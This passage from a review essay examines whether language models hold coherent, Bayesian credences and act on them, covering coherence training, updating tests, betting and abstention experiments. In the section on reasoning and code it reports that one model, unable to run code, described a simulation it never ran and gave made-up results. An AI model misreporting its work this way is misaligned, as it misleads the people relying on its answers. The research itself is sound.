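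Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates and answers related questions, then adjusts its probabilities to remove the arbitrage between them. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules, and its forecasts were no more accurate. So although coherence and accuracy are strongly correlated across models, making one model more coherent won't necessarily improve its forecasts. Good forecasters may be coherent because they have better information or reason more carefully, and adjusting a model's probabilities afterwards doesn't improve its information or reasoning.

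*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* describes a more targeted correction for models that accept claims too readily. The model generates alternatives to its original claim and states its confidence in each one separately. The method then divides the model's confidence in the original claim by the total for all the claims, including the original. If the model gave 90% to its own answer and 60% to each of two incompatible alternatives, the corrected confidence would be 0.9/2.1, or about 43%. The method uses incoherence as a clue to overconfidence, but it depends on the model generating suitable alternatives.

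In *Revealed Rationality*, Isaiah Andrews makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to train the model to be coherent. He suggests generating sets of related events, asking the model for their probabilities and using the arbitrage profit as a penalty. The penalty varies smoothly with the probabilities and can also cover different wordings of the same event. A second model could look for sets of questions on which the first does badly. Andrews reports no training experiment of his own, and he presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals because coherent probabilities could still be very inaccurate.

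Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on simple facts and penalised the profit a bettor could make from inconsistencies between its probabilities for a claim and its negation, or for the same claim in two formats. In later runs, he also penalised the squared error of its probabilities for claims whose truth was known.

| Training | Median arbitrage profit on negations | Correct on new facts | Correct on chains of comparisons |
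|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts and arbitrage penalty | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, arbitrage penalty and squared error | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

Without the squared-error term, the model became coherent in two of the four runs by giving probabilities that did not track the truth. Dragonevskiy found that it either gave every claim a probability of about 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the facts. Adding the squared error largely prevented this, although he also reduced the weight of the arbitrage penalty in the main later runs and selected the best version of the model from each run.

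The arbitrage penalty had its own effect, since training with the squared error but without the penalty reduced the negation profit to 0.118 and didn't reduce the profit from different formats. The benefits carried over to a second family of small models but were less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters. One of four runs on that model fell to 51% accuracy on facts, though a few later runs with different settings avoided this. These results have had no outside peer review, and they don't show what would happen with a much larger model.

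Matta and colleagues propose a similar method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which penalises Dutch books built from four kinds of logical relation. They report that it improved coherence more than training on the Brier score, including on questions unlike those used in training. Training for accuracy can also improve coherence. *Revealed Rationality* cites work by Nikhil Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding correct forecasts reduced arbitrage on the tests by Paleka and colleagues, even though the reward did not measure consistency.

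### From coherence to belief

Coherent probabilities alone do not show that a model has credences. A spreadsheet could pass the stock test by calculating the fraction of the last 60 returns that fell in each range and adding up the fractions for any event. Its arbitrage profit would be zero on all 14 questions, but few people would say that it believed anything about the stock. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs.

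A model can also pass coherence tests without giving useful probabilities. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, note that a model can satisfy a negation test by refusing to commit to either a claim or its opposite. Dragonevskiy found the reverse problem in the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, which had almost no measured incoherence on most tests but was nearly certain of almost everything. He concludes that the low incoherence scores resulted at least partly from this extreme confidence.

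What coherence shows depends on how the researcher asked the questions. If a model sees 14 questions together, it can use arithmetic to make its answers consistent, even if it made up the first few. Agreement between answers from separate sessions is better evidence that they have a common source, especially if it survives changes of wording and the addition of irrelevant remarks. Asking the questions together therefore improves the forecasts for a user, but makes their coherence less informative for a researcher who wants to know whether the model has stable opinions. Even answers from separate sessions could come from a fixed rule like a spreadsheet's.

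Incoherent answers are weak evidence that a model lacks beliefs, since people have beliefs and still make inconsistent probability judgments. A model's inconsistency may also come from how its confidence is measured, as the opposite errors in Qwen's verbal and token-probability confidence suggest. Incoherent answers do show that the stated numbers can't all be exact reports of a single coherent set of credences. The model may still have slightly incoherent credences, or coherent ones that it reports badly.

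None of these tests asks the model to choose anything, so passing them doesn't show whether it would act on the probabilities it states. A program can replace those probabilities with the nearest coherent set after the model has answered, which leaves the model itself unchanged. If the model gave an event a 60% chance but refused a bet on it at 2:1 odds, it will still refuse that bet after the correction. A training penalty does change the model, but it is also calculated only from stated probabilities, so it doesn't directly train the model to choose differently.

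Andrews describes a separate test for choices, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The model repeatedly divides a budget among tickets that pay out in different states of the world, at different prices each time. The test shows whether a single probability distribution and a single risk-averse or risk-neutral utility function could explain all the purchases. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had applied it to a language model. A model could still pass if it bought tickets according to one coherent set of probabilities but stated another.

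## Updating on evidence: the betting argument and the record of language models

A model can pass every coherence test at a single time and still respond badly to new evidence. Ramsey saw that a person's credence in one proposition given a second may differ from their credence in the first after learning the second. Philosophers later found a betting argument that the two credences should match, and researchers have tested whether language models update their probabilities this way.

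### Conditional bets and Bayes' rule

An agent's credence in $A$ given $B$, written $P(A \mid B)$, is its betting quotient for a conditional bet on $A$, with the price refunded if $B$ is false. Suppose a doctor would pay 60 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if a patient has diabetes, with a refund if the blood test is negative. Her credence in diabetes given a positive test is 0.6.

Coherence requires $P(A \mid B)$ to equal $P(A \text{ and } B)/P(B)$, and Bayes' rule follows:

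$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

$P(A)$ is the prior, $P(B \mid A)$ is the likelihood of the evidence, and $P(A \mid B)$ is the posterior. Suppose the doctor's prior for diabetes is 0.4, and she thinks the test is positive for three quarters of patients who have diabetes and a third of those who don't. Her credence in a positive result is $0.75 \times 0.4 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.6 = 0.5$, so the posterior is $0.75 \times 0.4/0.5 = 0.6$. Equivalently, she starts with odds of 2 to 3, multiplies them by the ratio of the two likelihoods, 2.25, and gets 3 to 2.

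The doctor holds all these credences before the test. Conditionalization is the norm that if she then learns $B$ and nothing else, her new credence in $A$ should equal her old $P(A \mid B)$. A doctor whose credence stays at 0.4 after a positive result breaks this norm, even if her credences are coherent both before and after.

### A sure loss from bets at two times

The philosopher David Lewis devised a betting argument for conditionalization, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose the doctor plans to ignore the test result and keep her credence at 0.4. Before the result is known, a bettor sells her the conditional ticket for 60 cents and a ticket that pays 20 cents if the test is positive for 10 cents. If the test is positive, he then buys a one-dollar ticket on diabetes from her at her new price of 40 cents. The table shows her gains and losses in cents.

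| Her trade | Positive test, diabetes | Positive test, no diabetes | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the conditional ticket for 60 | +40 | −60 | 0 |
| Buys the ticket on a positive test for 10 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| Sells a diabetes ticket for 40 after a positive test | −60 | +40 | No trade |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Each trade is fair by her credences when she makes it, yet she loses 10 cents whatever happens. In general, the loss on one-dollar tickets is $P(B)$ times the gap between $P(A \mid B)$ and the credence she plans to adopt. If she planned to adopt a credence above 0.6, the bettor would reverse the two trades on diabetes. If she planned to adopt exactly 0.6, the gap would be zero and he would gain nothing.

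The main objection is that the bettor has to know her plan. Suppose he sells her the first two tickets expecting her to stay at 0.4, but a positive result moves her to 0.8. If she then sells for 80 cents a ticket like the one she bought for 60, she gains 20 cents, and she gains another 10 from the ticket on the test. Someone who changes her mind unpredictably is therefore not open to a guaranteed loss.

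Defenders reply that the argument is about updating rules. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* presents it as applying to an agent that follows some rule, and *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) describes Lewis's result as covering every rule except conditionalization, in certain natural learning situations. This reply narrows the conclusion, since the argument then does not apply to an agent without a rule. But the doctor can see that her plan is bad without thinking about bettors. If the test is positive, her present credences give a credence of 0.4 an expected squared error of 0.28 and a credence of 0.6 an expected squared error of 0.24. Someone with no plan could use the same calculation to choose one.

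Bets at different times can also support a much less plausible norm. The Reflection Principle requires people to defer to their own future credences, so given that tomorrow's credence in $A$ will be 0.9, today's should be 0.9 too. Someone who expects to be drunk by midnight, and to feel sure then that they can drive home safely, shouldn't adopt that confidence now. Yet a bettor who knew about the coming change could exploit the drinker just as he exploits the doctor. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* considers whether such cases discredit all arguments of this kind, including Lewis's, and rejects Rachael Briggs's proposed test for separating the good ones from the bad. The drinker expects to lose good judgment, while the doctor expects only to learn a test result, so the case for conditionalization seems safer when the agent trusts the way it will learn.

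### Diabetes records

A researcher can test a model against Bayes' rule by asking it for a prior, the likelihoods of some evidence, and a posterior after revealing the evidence. The researcher then compares the model's posterior with the one implied by its prior and likelihoods. *BASIL* (2025) uses this comparison to study models that defer too much to users, and it uses "beliefs" to mean the probabilities a model gives when asked.

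Pal and colleagues used 767 medical records, each with measurements such as age, blood glucose and blood pressure. They split each patient's measurements at random into two groups and showed the model one group. The model had to answer T if the profile would count as diabetic and F if not, and the probabilities of these two tokens gave the prior. They then revealed the other measurements in the same conversation and obtained the posterior in the same way. They also obtained the likelihood of the new measurements for a diabetic and for a non-diabetic patient, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the posterior should be.

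The average squared distance between the posterior a model gave and the calculated posterior was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models. A squared distance of 0.06 corresponds to a typical gap of about 24 percentage points, and 0.25 to a gap of 50. Every model except GPT-4o gave posteriors that, despite the extra measurements, predicted the real diagnosis less well than its own priors, and also less well than the calculated posteriors.

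The readout may account for part of this. A model that answers with the more likely label should answer T when its credence in diabetes is 0.6, so it could reasonably put almost all its probability on that token. A change in credence from 0.4 to 0.6 could then look like a change from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Pal and colleagues had tried asking for probabilities in words, but the models often refused, probably because of safety training on medical questions.

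### Larger models and the size of their updates

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models that had been pretrained to predict text but not trained further. In one of their ten categories, the text describes a conversation about literature, and the speaker then names a favorite author. They compared the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" with and without an earlier sentence in which the speaker prefers reading social observers. The observed update is the resulting change in the log odds between the two names. For the expected update, they put the author's name first and measured how much more probable the sentence was after one name than after the other.

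Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates, computed over 6,460 comparisons. They also report the slope of the observed updates against the expected ones, which is 1 if the two are always equal. The table gives results for a small and a large model in each family.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 |
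| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906). The larger models also did better on most benchmarks of general ability, so size may matter partly because it improves general ability.

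A high coefficient is possible even when the updates are the wrong size. If the doctor always changed her log odds by half the correct amount, her coefficient would still be 1. A positive test would move her from 0.4 to 0.5 instead of 0.6, and Lewis's bettor could still take 5 cents from her. All the models had slopes well below 1. Imran and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect it is related to how improbable the evidence sentences were compared with the authors' names.

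Even a perfect predictor of text could fall short on this test. The likelihood comes from text in which the author's name appears before the remark about social observers, and the posterior comes from text in which the name appears after it. People who write the name first may differ from people who write the remark first. The two probabilities therefore involve slightly different events, while Bayes' rule applies to a single probability distribution over the same events.

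### Drift without new evidence

An agent that plans to conditionalize can't expect its credence to rise or fall on average. The doctor's credence will be 0.6 if the test is positive and 0.2 if it is negative. Each result has probability one half, so her expected future credence is 0.4, the same as her present one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for this property by having a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence, with its earlier answers visible. They took the probability of each option from the model's token probabilities. Because only the model's own randomly sampled answers are added to the text, the average probabilities across many such sequences should stay level. When Llama 3.1 8B answered a question from a commonsense benchmark, these averages drifted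 markedly over about the first five answers and then steadied.

The drift shrank when the researchers began the sequence with five answers drawn from the model in the ordinary way. It also shrank when they trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones, and combining the two methods shrank it most. They found the same pattern in OLMo 3 7B.

Steadier probabilities were not always better. Llama's accuracy on the commonsense benchmark was 78% when it was asked directly but only 50% when the researchers used long sequences without starting answers. Five starting answers restored it to 78%, but the calibration error was 0.197, compared with 0.107 for direct questions. Extra training reduced the error to 0.067, with an accuracy of 77%. Kim and colleagues describe the martingale property as necessary for Bayesian updating but not sufficient. The doctor who ignores her test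 satisfies the property, because her credence stays at 0.4 whatever the result, but she does not update on the evidence.

### Reasoning and code

*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports much better results for models that can reason before they answer. In the first of its two tasks, a game of Twenty Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify one of 40 animals, and the researchers compare its probabilities with those implied by its own likelihoods for each answer. In the second, set in an invented world of proteins, the prompt gives the model a prior over eight proteins and the exact statistics of their properties, so the correct posterior doesn't depend on the model's own beliefs.

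Without reasoning, all five models tested deviated far from Bayes' rule on both tasks. By the end, they gave the right animal or protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions or experiments. In one simple protein problem, Gemma 4 31B split its probability 0.643 to 0.357 between two candidates when the correct split was 0.967 to 0.033. With reasoning, it gave exactly the correct split. In Twenty Questions, which used the model's own likelihoods, reasoning made its updates mostly consistent over up to ten questions.

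Harder protein problems have no exact formula, and the natural method is to simulate many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method, but when it could not run code, it described a simulation it had not run and reported made-up results. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation. The following posteriors are for one of these problems.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code | Reference answer |
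|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.102 | 0.372 | 0.360 |
| Glycorectin | 0.008 | 0.214 | 0.216 |
| Luminase | 0.043 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.847 | 0.266 | 0.261 |

The protein results show that a model can apply Bayes' rule when given the numbers. They are weaker evidence about how it revises its own opinions, for which Twenty Questions is the more relevant task.

### Why the results differ

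The age of the models explains some of the disagreement. Pal and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Imran and colleagues tested GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Newer models have superseded all of these. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, which did well with reasoning in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, are much more recent. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the diabetes records and almost perfectly on the hard protein problems with code, so the task and the method of measurement must matter too.

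Likelihoods are especially hard to obtain. A model may have a sensible estimate of a patient's risk but none of how often diabetics have a particular combination of glucose, weight and age. Any such combination is rare, and small errors in small probabilities can greatly change their ratio. Suppose a model's likelihoods are 0.014 and 0.016 but it rounds them to 0.01 and 0.02. With a prior of 0.4, the implied posterior falls from 0.37 to 0.25, although the model's underlying estimates are the same. Pal and colleagues don't give the prompt they used for likelihoods, so it is hard to judge how much of their gap comes from such errors. Noise in the likelihoods would also flatten the slopes that Imran and colleagues measured, so the models may respond to evidence more than those slopes suggest.

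*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studies games between two models, where the evidence is the opponent's move. It takes the likelihood of each move from the opponent's own action probabilities instead of asking the tested model for it. It then applies the coherence coefficient both to the beliefs the tested model states and to those a probe extracts from its activations. Using the opponent's probabilities makes the likelihoods more reliable, but the test then measures whether the model understands its opponent as well as whether it is consistent with itself.

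Poor likelihoods can also make Bayesian updating the worse policy. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others followed a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation from the models' own probabilities. The researchers conclude that those probabilities describe the world poorly. In the diabetes experiment, exact calculation usually did better than the models' direct answers, so neither method is always better. A model that departs from Bayes' rule may be correcting for its own bad likelihoods, though an ideal reasoner would correct the likelihoods instead.

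### Conversations that share no memory

Lewis's bettor trades with the same agent at two times. A single conversation with a chatbot resembles this because the model's earlier answers are still in its context when the new evidence arrives, but separate conversations don't if the system has no memory between them. Imran and colleagues used a separate instance of the model for each probability, so no instance revised an earlier answer.

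If each conversation counts as a different agent, a difference between their credences is just a disagreement. A trader could buy a ticket that pays out if a patient has diabetes for 40 cents from one doctor and sell it for 60 cents to another, without either doctor being irrational. The betting argument would then apply only within a single conversation.

If the agent is instead the model with its fixed parameters, its answers in separate conversations reveal an updating rule. Before the real test result arrives, a bettor can open a new chat, state that the result was positive and ask for the probability of diabetes. He learns the model's plan this way, apart from random variation in the answers, so the objection that nobody knows the plan is much weaker than it is for people. The betting argument would show a fault in the rule, provided that the model has credences.

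The bettor must still make sure that both conversations concern the same evidence. When a user reports a positive test, the fact that they chose to report it is additional evidence, which is missing when the model is only asked to suppose that the test is positive. If people mention positive results mainly when they have symptoms, the probability of disease should be higher after a report than under the supposition. An experimenter can reduce this problem by stating in both prompts that the clinic reports every result.

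*From Prompts to Posteriors* also found that simple incoherence was far more common between conversations than within one, and attributes this to the lack of a lasting shared representation. Such incoherence can expose users to losses even if no single agent is at fault.

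## Whether language models act on the probabilities they state

A language model could state coherent probabilities and still not act on them, just as a doctor could hold coherent probabilities, update them correctly on every test result, and still send home the patients she thought most likely to be ill. To test this, researchers compare a model's stated probability with its choice on the same case. They have done so with bets, medical decisions and abstention, and their results seem to conflict.

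### Bets on open questions

Pal and colleagues used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, including whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They asked the seven models from their diabetes experiment for probabilities, measuring both verbal and token-probability confidence. They then gave each model an imaginary $100, offered it bets priced at the Metaculus probability, and told it to maximise either linear or logarithmic utility.

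Under linear utility, the best bet is the whole $100 on whichever side the model's own credence makes a bargain. Logarithmic utility rises by the same amount each time wealth doubles, so losing everything is infinitely bad and the bettor always holds some money back. Suppose a bettor with credence $p$ spends a fraction $f$ of its money on tickets at price $q$, each of which pays 1 if the event occurs. Its expected utility, starting from a wealth of 1, is

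$$p\log\left(1+f\,\frac{1-q}{q}\right)+(1-p)\log(1-f).$$

When $p$ is above $q$, this is highest at

$$f=\frac{p-q}{1-q}.$$

Gamblers call this the Kelly criterion. When $p$ is below $q$, the bettor should bet against the event and spend a fraction $(q-p)/q$.

For example, a bettor with $100 and a credence of 0.7 should spend $40 on tickets priced at 50 cents. That buys 80 tickets, so the bettor ends up with $140 or $60. With a credence of 0.52, the right stake is only $4.

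Pal and colleagues first measured how far each bet was from the best bet given the model's own stated probability. Under logarithmic utility, most models did worse than a bettor who never bet, and worse than one who gave every event a 50% chance. This measure heavily penalizes cautious bets when a model's stated probability is extreme. At a price of 50 cents, the best stake for a stated probability of 0.99 is $98, so a cautious bet on the right side counts as a large error.

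They therefore also checked only whether the model had bet on the side its stated probability favored. No model did this more than 79% of the time under either utility or either readout, and the GPT models often bet on the other side more than half the time. Random betting would pick the favored side about half the time.

The failures don't seem to come from an inability to calculate. In a control experiment, the models bet on a fair coin with heads priced at 0.25 or 0.75. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash placed exactly the right bet every time, even though the prompt included an incorrect worked example. In that example, the stake against an event with a credence of 0.15 and a price of 0.25 was $13.30, but the Kelly criterion gives $40. Gemma 2 9B, a small model, chose the wrong side in two of the four versions, so its results on the Metaculus questions are weaker evidence about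 whether it acts on its stated probabilities.

Pal and colleagues also report a correlation of about 85 to 90% between the sides each model chose under the two utilities. They conclude that the models' actions are consistent with each other but not with the models' stated beliefs.

### What a model can learn from the price

That conclusion may depend on how Pal and colleagues presented the bets. They write that they stressed to the model that the market was fair and arbitrage-free, but in the example prompt in their appendix they tell it that the market "is inefficient and may not reflect the true odds". If the model believes that the price is fair, it should adopt the price as its own probability, and then no bet is worth making. Even if the market is inefficient, the price is still good evidence, because at least 100 people had forecast each question.

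The example prompt also shows the model the price before telling it to estimate the probability itself. The model may therefore bet on an estimate that takes the price into account, while Pal and colleagues compared the bet with an estimate the model gave without seeing the price. This is an example of the problem Ramsey noticed, that offering a bet changes the opinion the experimenter wants to measure.

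However, updating toward the market price explains small bets much better than reversed ones, because it can't by itself make a model bet on the wrong side. Suppose the model states 0.60, sees a price of 0.50 and lowers its estimate to 0.52. It should now stake $4 instead of $20, but still bet on the event.

Random variation could account for the rest. If the model's estimates vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, an estimate centered on 0.60 falls below the price about 16% of the time, and one centered on 0.52 does so about 42% of the time. But then two separate bets on the same question would agree only about half the time. The models' bets under the two utilities agreed far more often than that, so something stable must have influenced which side they chose.

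One possible explanation is the prompt's example, which describes a trader whose estimate is ten points above the price and who bets on "Yes". A model that followed this example would bet on "Yes" whatever probability it had stated earlier, and would do so under both utilities if both prompts contained a similar example. Another is that the price led the model to reconsider the question and reach a different opinion, rather than just move part of the way toward the market. The prompt also required a bet, so a model that had come to agree with the market couldn't decline to bet.

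As in the diabetes experiment, token probabilities may exaggerate the models' opinions. At a price of 0.10, a model with a credence of 0.20 should bet on the event, but if its confidence is recorded as 0.02, it will appear that it should bet against it. Exaggeration can't fully explain the mismatch, because the bets also failed to match verbal confidence.

A better test would compare the bets with the estimate the prompt told the model to form after seeing the price. If they matched, the models would be acting on their current opinions, and the mismatch would show only that their opinions had changed. If they did not match, Pal and colleagues' conclusion would be much harder to avoid.

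Among the seven models tested, those with better-calibrated token probabilities tended to bet less consistently with those probabilities. The rank correlations were −0.46 under linear utility and −0.25 under logarithmic utility. With so few models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

### Stakes as a signal of confidence

The size of a bet may be informative even when nobody knows whether it matches a stated probability. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) ran a small pilot in which three models predicted whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition, they only answered yes or no. In the other, they also started with a million units of an invented currency and bet between 1 and 100,000 units on each prediction at even odds.

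Betting made little difference to accuracy, which was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without them (p = .089). But the models were right much more often when they bet more.

| Stake | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Some of this pattern probably comes from the order of the bets. The models made their predictions in four rounds and learned the results after each. Their accuracy in the betting condition rose from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last. Their average wealth grew from 1 million units to 4.3 million by the start of the last round, so they could place larger bets as their predictions improved. In one run, Qwen 3 Max staked one unit on each of its 150 first-round predictions, and those bets make up about a sixth of the lowest row. Comparing stakes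 within each round would remove the effect of order.

The stakes also can't be converted into probabilities without knowing what the models were trying to do. Todasco told them to maximise their final balance. A model that did this by maximising its expected winnings in the first round would have put 100,000 units on each of its ten or so surest predictions and almost nothing on the rest, but the models spread their bets much more widely. Their stakes therefore give at most a ranking of the predictions by confidence. Since Todasco didn't also ask the models to state probabilities, we can't tell from the pilot whether their stakes would have matched them.

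### When the outcome helps predict the action

Pal and colleagues had to assume that the models adopted the utility in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues avoided this assumption by testing two things that should hold for almost any utility. They asked four models how likely each patient was to have a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

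The first test checks whether a model's decisions depend on information missing from its reports. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.3 that each of 100 patients is ill, and 30 of them are. If 0.3 is the credence behind its decisions, the model has no further information about which patients are ill. It may still vary its decisions at random, but it should diagnose illness at the same rate in ill and healthy patients. If it diagnoses 20 of the 30 ill patients and 14 of the 70 healthy ones, its decisions must depend on information about the illness that its reports leave out.

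Given the report, the action $a$ should be independent of the true state $\theta$. This holds even for an agent that systematically overweights or underweights probabilities, because its decision still depends on the state only through its credence.

To test whether language models act on the probabilities they state, Yamin and colleagues estimated the conditional mutual information between the outcome and the model's action, given its stated probability. This measures how much knowing the outcome helps predict the action when the stated probability is already known. It should be zero for a rational agent that reports its real credence. The estimate was above zero in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical conditions.

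To see how much this mattered, they trained a program to predict each decision, first from the report alone, then from the report and the true outcome. The table shows how much adding the outcome reduced the program's prediction error, measured by the logarithmic score.

| Condition | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4% | 4.2% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
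| Crying in children | 14.8% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Fever in children | 12.7% | 4.7% | 22.8% | 8.4% |
| Diabetes | 2.8% | 0.2% | −2.4% | 12.3% |

Half of the reductions were below 5%. A rational agent could act differently on two patients with the same probability of illness if, for instance, it considered a missed diagnosis worse in a young child. Giving the program the patient's symptoms and measurements as well allows for this. The reductions were then usually smaller, but 12 of the 16 remained statistically significant.

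The two measures sometimes disagree badly. Llama on crying had the largest mutual information, 0.42, but one of the smallest reductions in prediction error. With three possible actions, an ideal program should be able to use that much information to cut its error by at least a quarter. Either the actual program missed most of the available information or the estimate was much too high, so the result in all 16 combinations is less decisive than it sounds.

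Imprecise reports could also cause a model to fail this test. Suppose a model diagnoses every patient for whom its credence is above 0.3, but sometimes reports 0.3 when its credence is actually 0.2 or 0.4. Among the patients given 0.3, it diagnoses only those with a credence of 0.4, who will be ill more often if its credences are at all accurate. Whether a patient is ill then helps to predict the diagnosis, even though the model acted on its credence every time. Smolin and Wilder address this by estimating one underlying credence from many answers about the same case. For capable models, the true outcome then typically did little to help predict their answers, which suggests that noise explains much of what Yamin and colleagues found.

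Passing the test would prove little. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass.

### Do higher probabilities lead to more diagnoses?

Their second test checks whether decisions change in the right direction. Whatever a model's utilities are, the difference in expected utility between diagnosing and ruling out a condition changes linearly with the condition's probability. As the reported probability rises, the model should therefore become steadily more likely to choose one action over the other. Yamin and colleagues grouped the reported probabilities from lowest to highest and looked for pairs of groups in which the choices moved significantly in the wrong direction.

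GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations for any pair of actions in any of the four conditions. Between diagnosing and ruling out, only Llama had violations, in half of its comparisons for diabetes. Most of the other violations involved deferring. DeepSeek-R1, for example, had violations in 30% of its comparisons between deferring and ruling out heart disease.

GPT-5's result shows that its decisions followed the order in which its reported probabilities ranked the patients, but not that it switched from one action to the other at a sensible probability. A model that diagnosed diabetes only above 99% would also pass, as would one that diagnosed everyone above 1%, because the test doesn't assume particular utilities. If a model had stable utilities, its switching point would reveal how heavily it weighted false diagnoses relative to missed ones.

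Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's probability for a patient equalled the average of its probabilities after learning some further fact, weighted by how likely it thought each version of the fact was. Models that did better on the tests of whether they acted on their stated probabilities did not consistently do better on this one. Whether a model's stated probabilities are coherent is therefore a separate question from whether they match its actions, in practice as well as in theory.

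### Abstention and activation steering

The evidence that models use something like confidence is strongest for abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) describes a four-phase experiment. In the first phase, models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and the experimenters recorded their confidence. In the second, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

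In the first phase of the experiment, GPT-4o had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it skipped 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. The experimenters used its token-probability confidence from the first phase, adjusted for calibration, to predict which questions it would skip. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstention by about 12 points. The standardised effect of confidence was about ten times that of question difficulty, wording or the availability of relevant information online.

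When GPT-4o's confidence was about 77%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. This figure is high partly because the prompt included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

In the third phase, the experimenters tried to change confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could alter. They averaged the model's activations over 25 questions on which it strongly favored its answer over abstaining, and subtracted the average over 25 questions on which it favored its answer only weakly. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed new questions, a method called activation steering. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering toward high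 confidence.

The experimenters attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. This division is less informative than it looks, because the measured shift in confidence is almost the same thing as the decision. Gemma always chose the option with the highest token probability, so it abstained exactly when the option to abstain had a higher probability than every answer. The shift in confidence is the change in the gap between those same probabilities, so we would expect it to explain most of the effect.

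The steering pattern has a similar weakness because the experimenters selected the questions by comparing the model's preference for answering with its preference for abstaining. The pattern may therefore represent a tendency to answer as much as a belief that the answer is correct. The experiment shows that an internal state controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that this state is a credence.

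In the last phase, the experimenters told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they skipped. But they did not apply the thresholds exactly. According to the statistical model fitted to GPT-4o's choices, when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 46%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, although it would have answered every time if it had followed the instruction literally.

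Other models made different errors. Each extra point of confidence offset 1.80 points of threshold for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3. The wording of the instruction also had a large effect on Gemma. With GPT-4o's prompt, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, so the experimenters tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

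### Confidence as commitment

In a June 2026 paper, Kumaran, who led the abstention experiment, examined what verbal confidence measures. He found that it predicts abstention better than it predicts correctness. He collected the confidence ratings before mentioning abstention, so they could not simply follow from the decision whether to abstain.

Kumaran used the same score to measure how well confidence predicted the model's decision and how well it predicted correctness, with 0.5 for guessing. Ratings on the labelled scale predicted the decision better than correctness by a median of 0.13 across eight combinations of model and benchmark. For token-probability confidence, the median difference was only about 0.02. In four reasoning models, the median difference for verbal confidence was 0.16, and verbal confidence predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 cases. However,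 Kumaran showed these models their earlier written reasoning when asking for the rating and again when asking for the decision, so a remark such as "I'm not certain" could have influenced both.

The advantage alone doesn't show that verbal confidence is about anything other than correctness. Imagine a model that abstains whenever its rating is below 60. Its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, however badly they predict which answers are right. Kumaran therefore compares two accounts:

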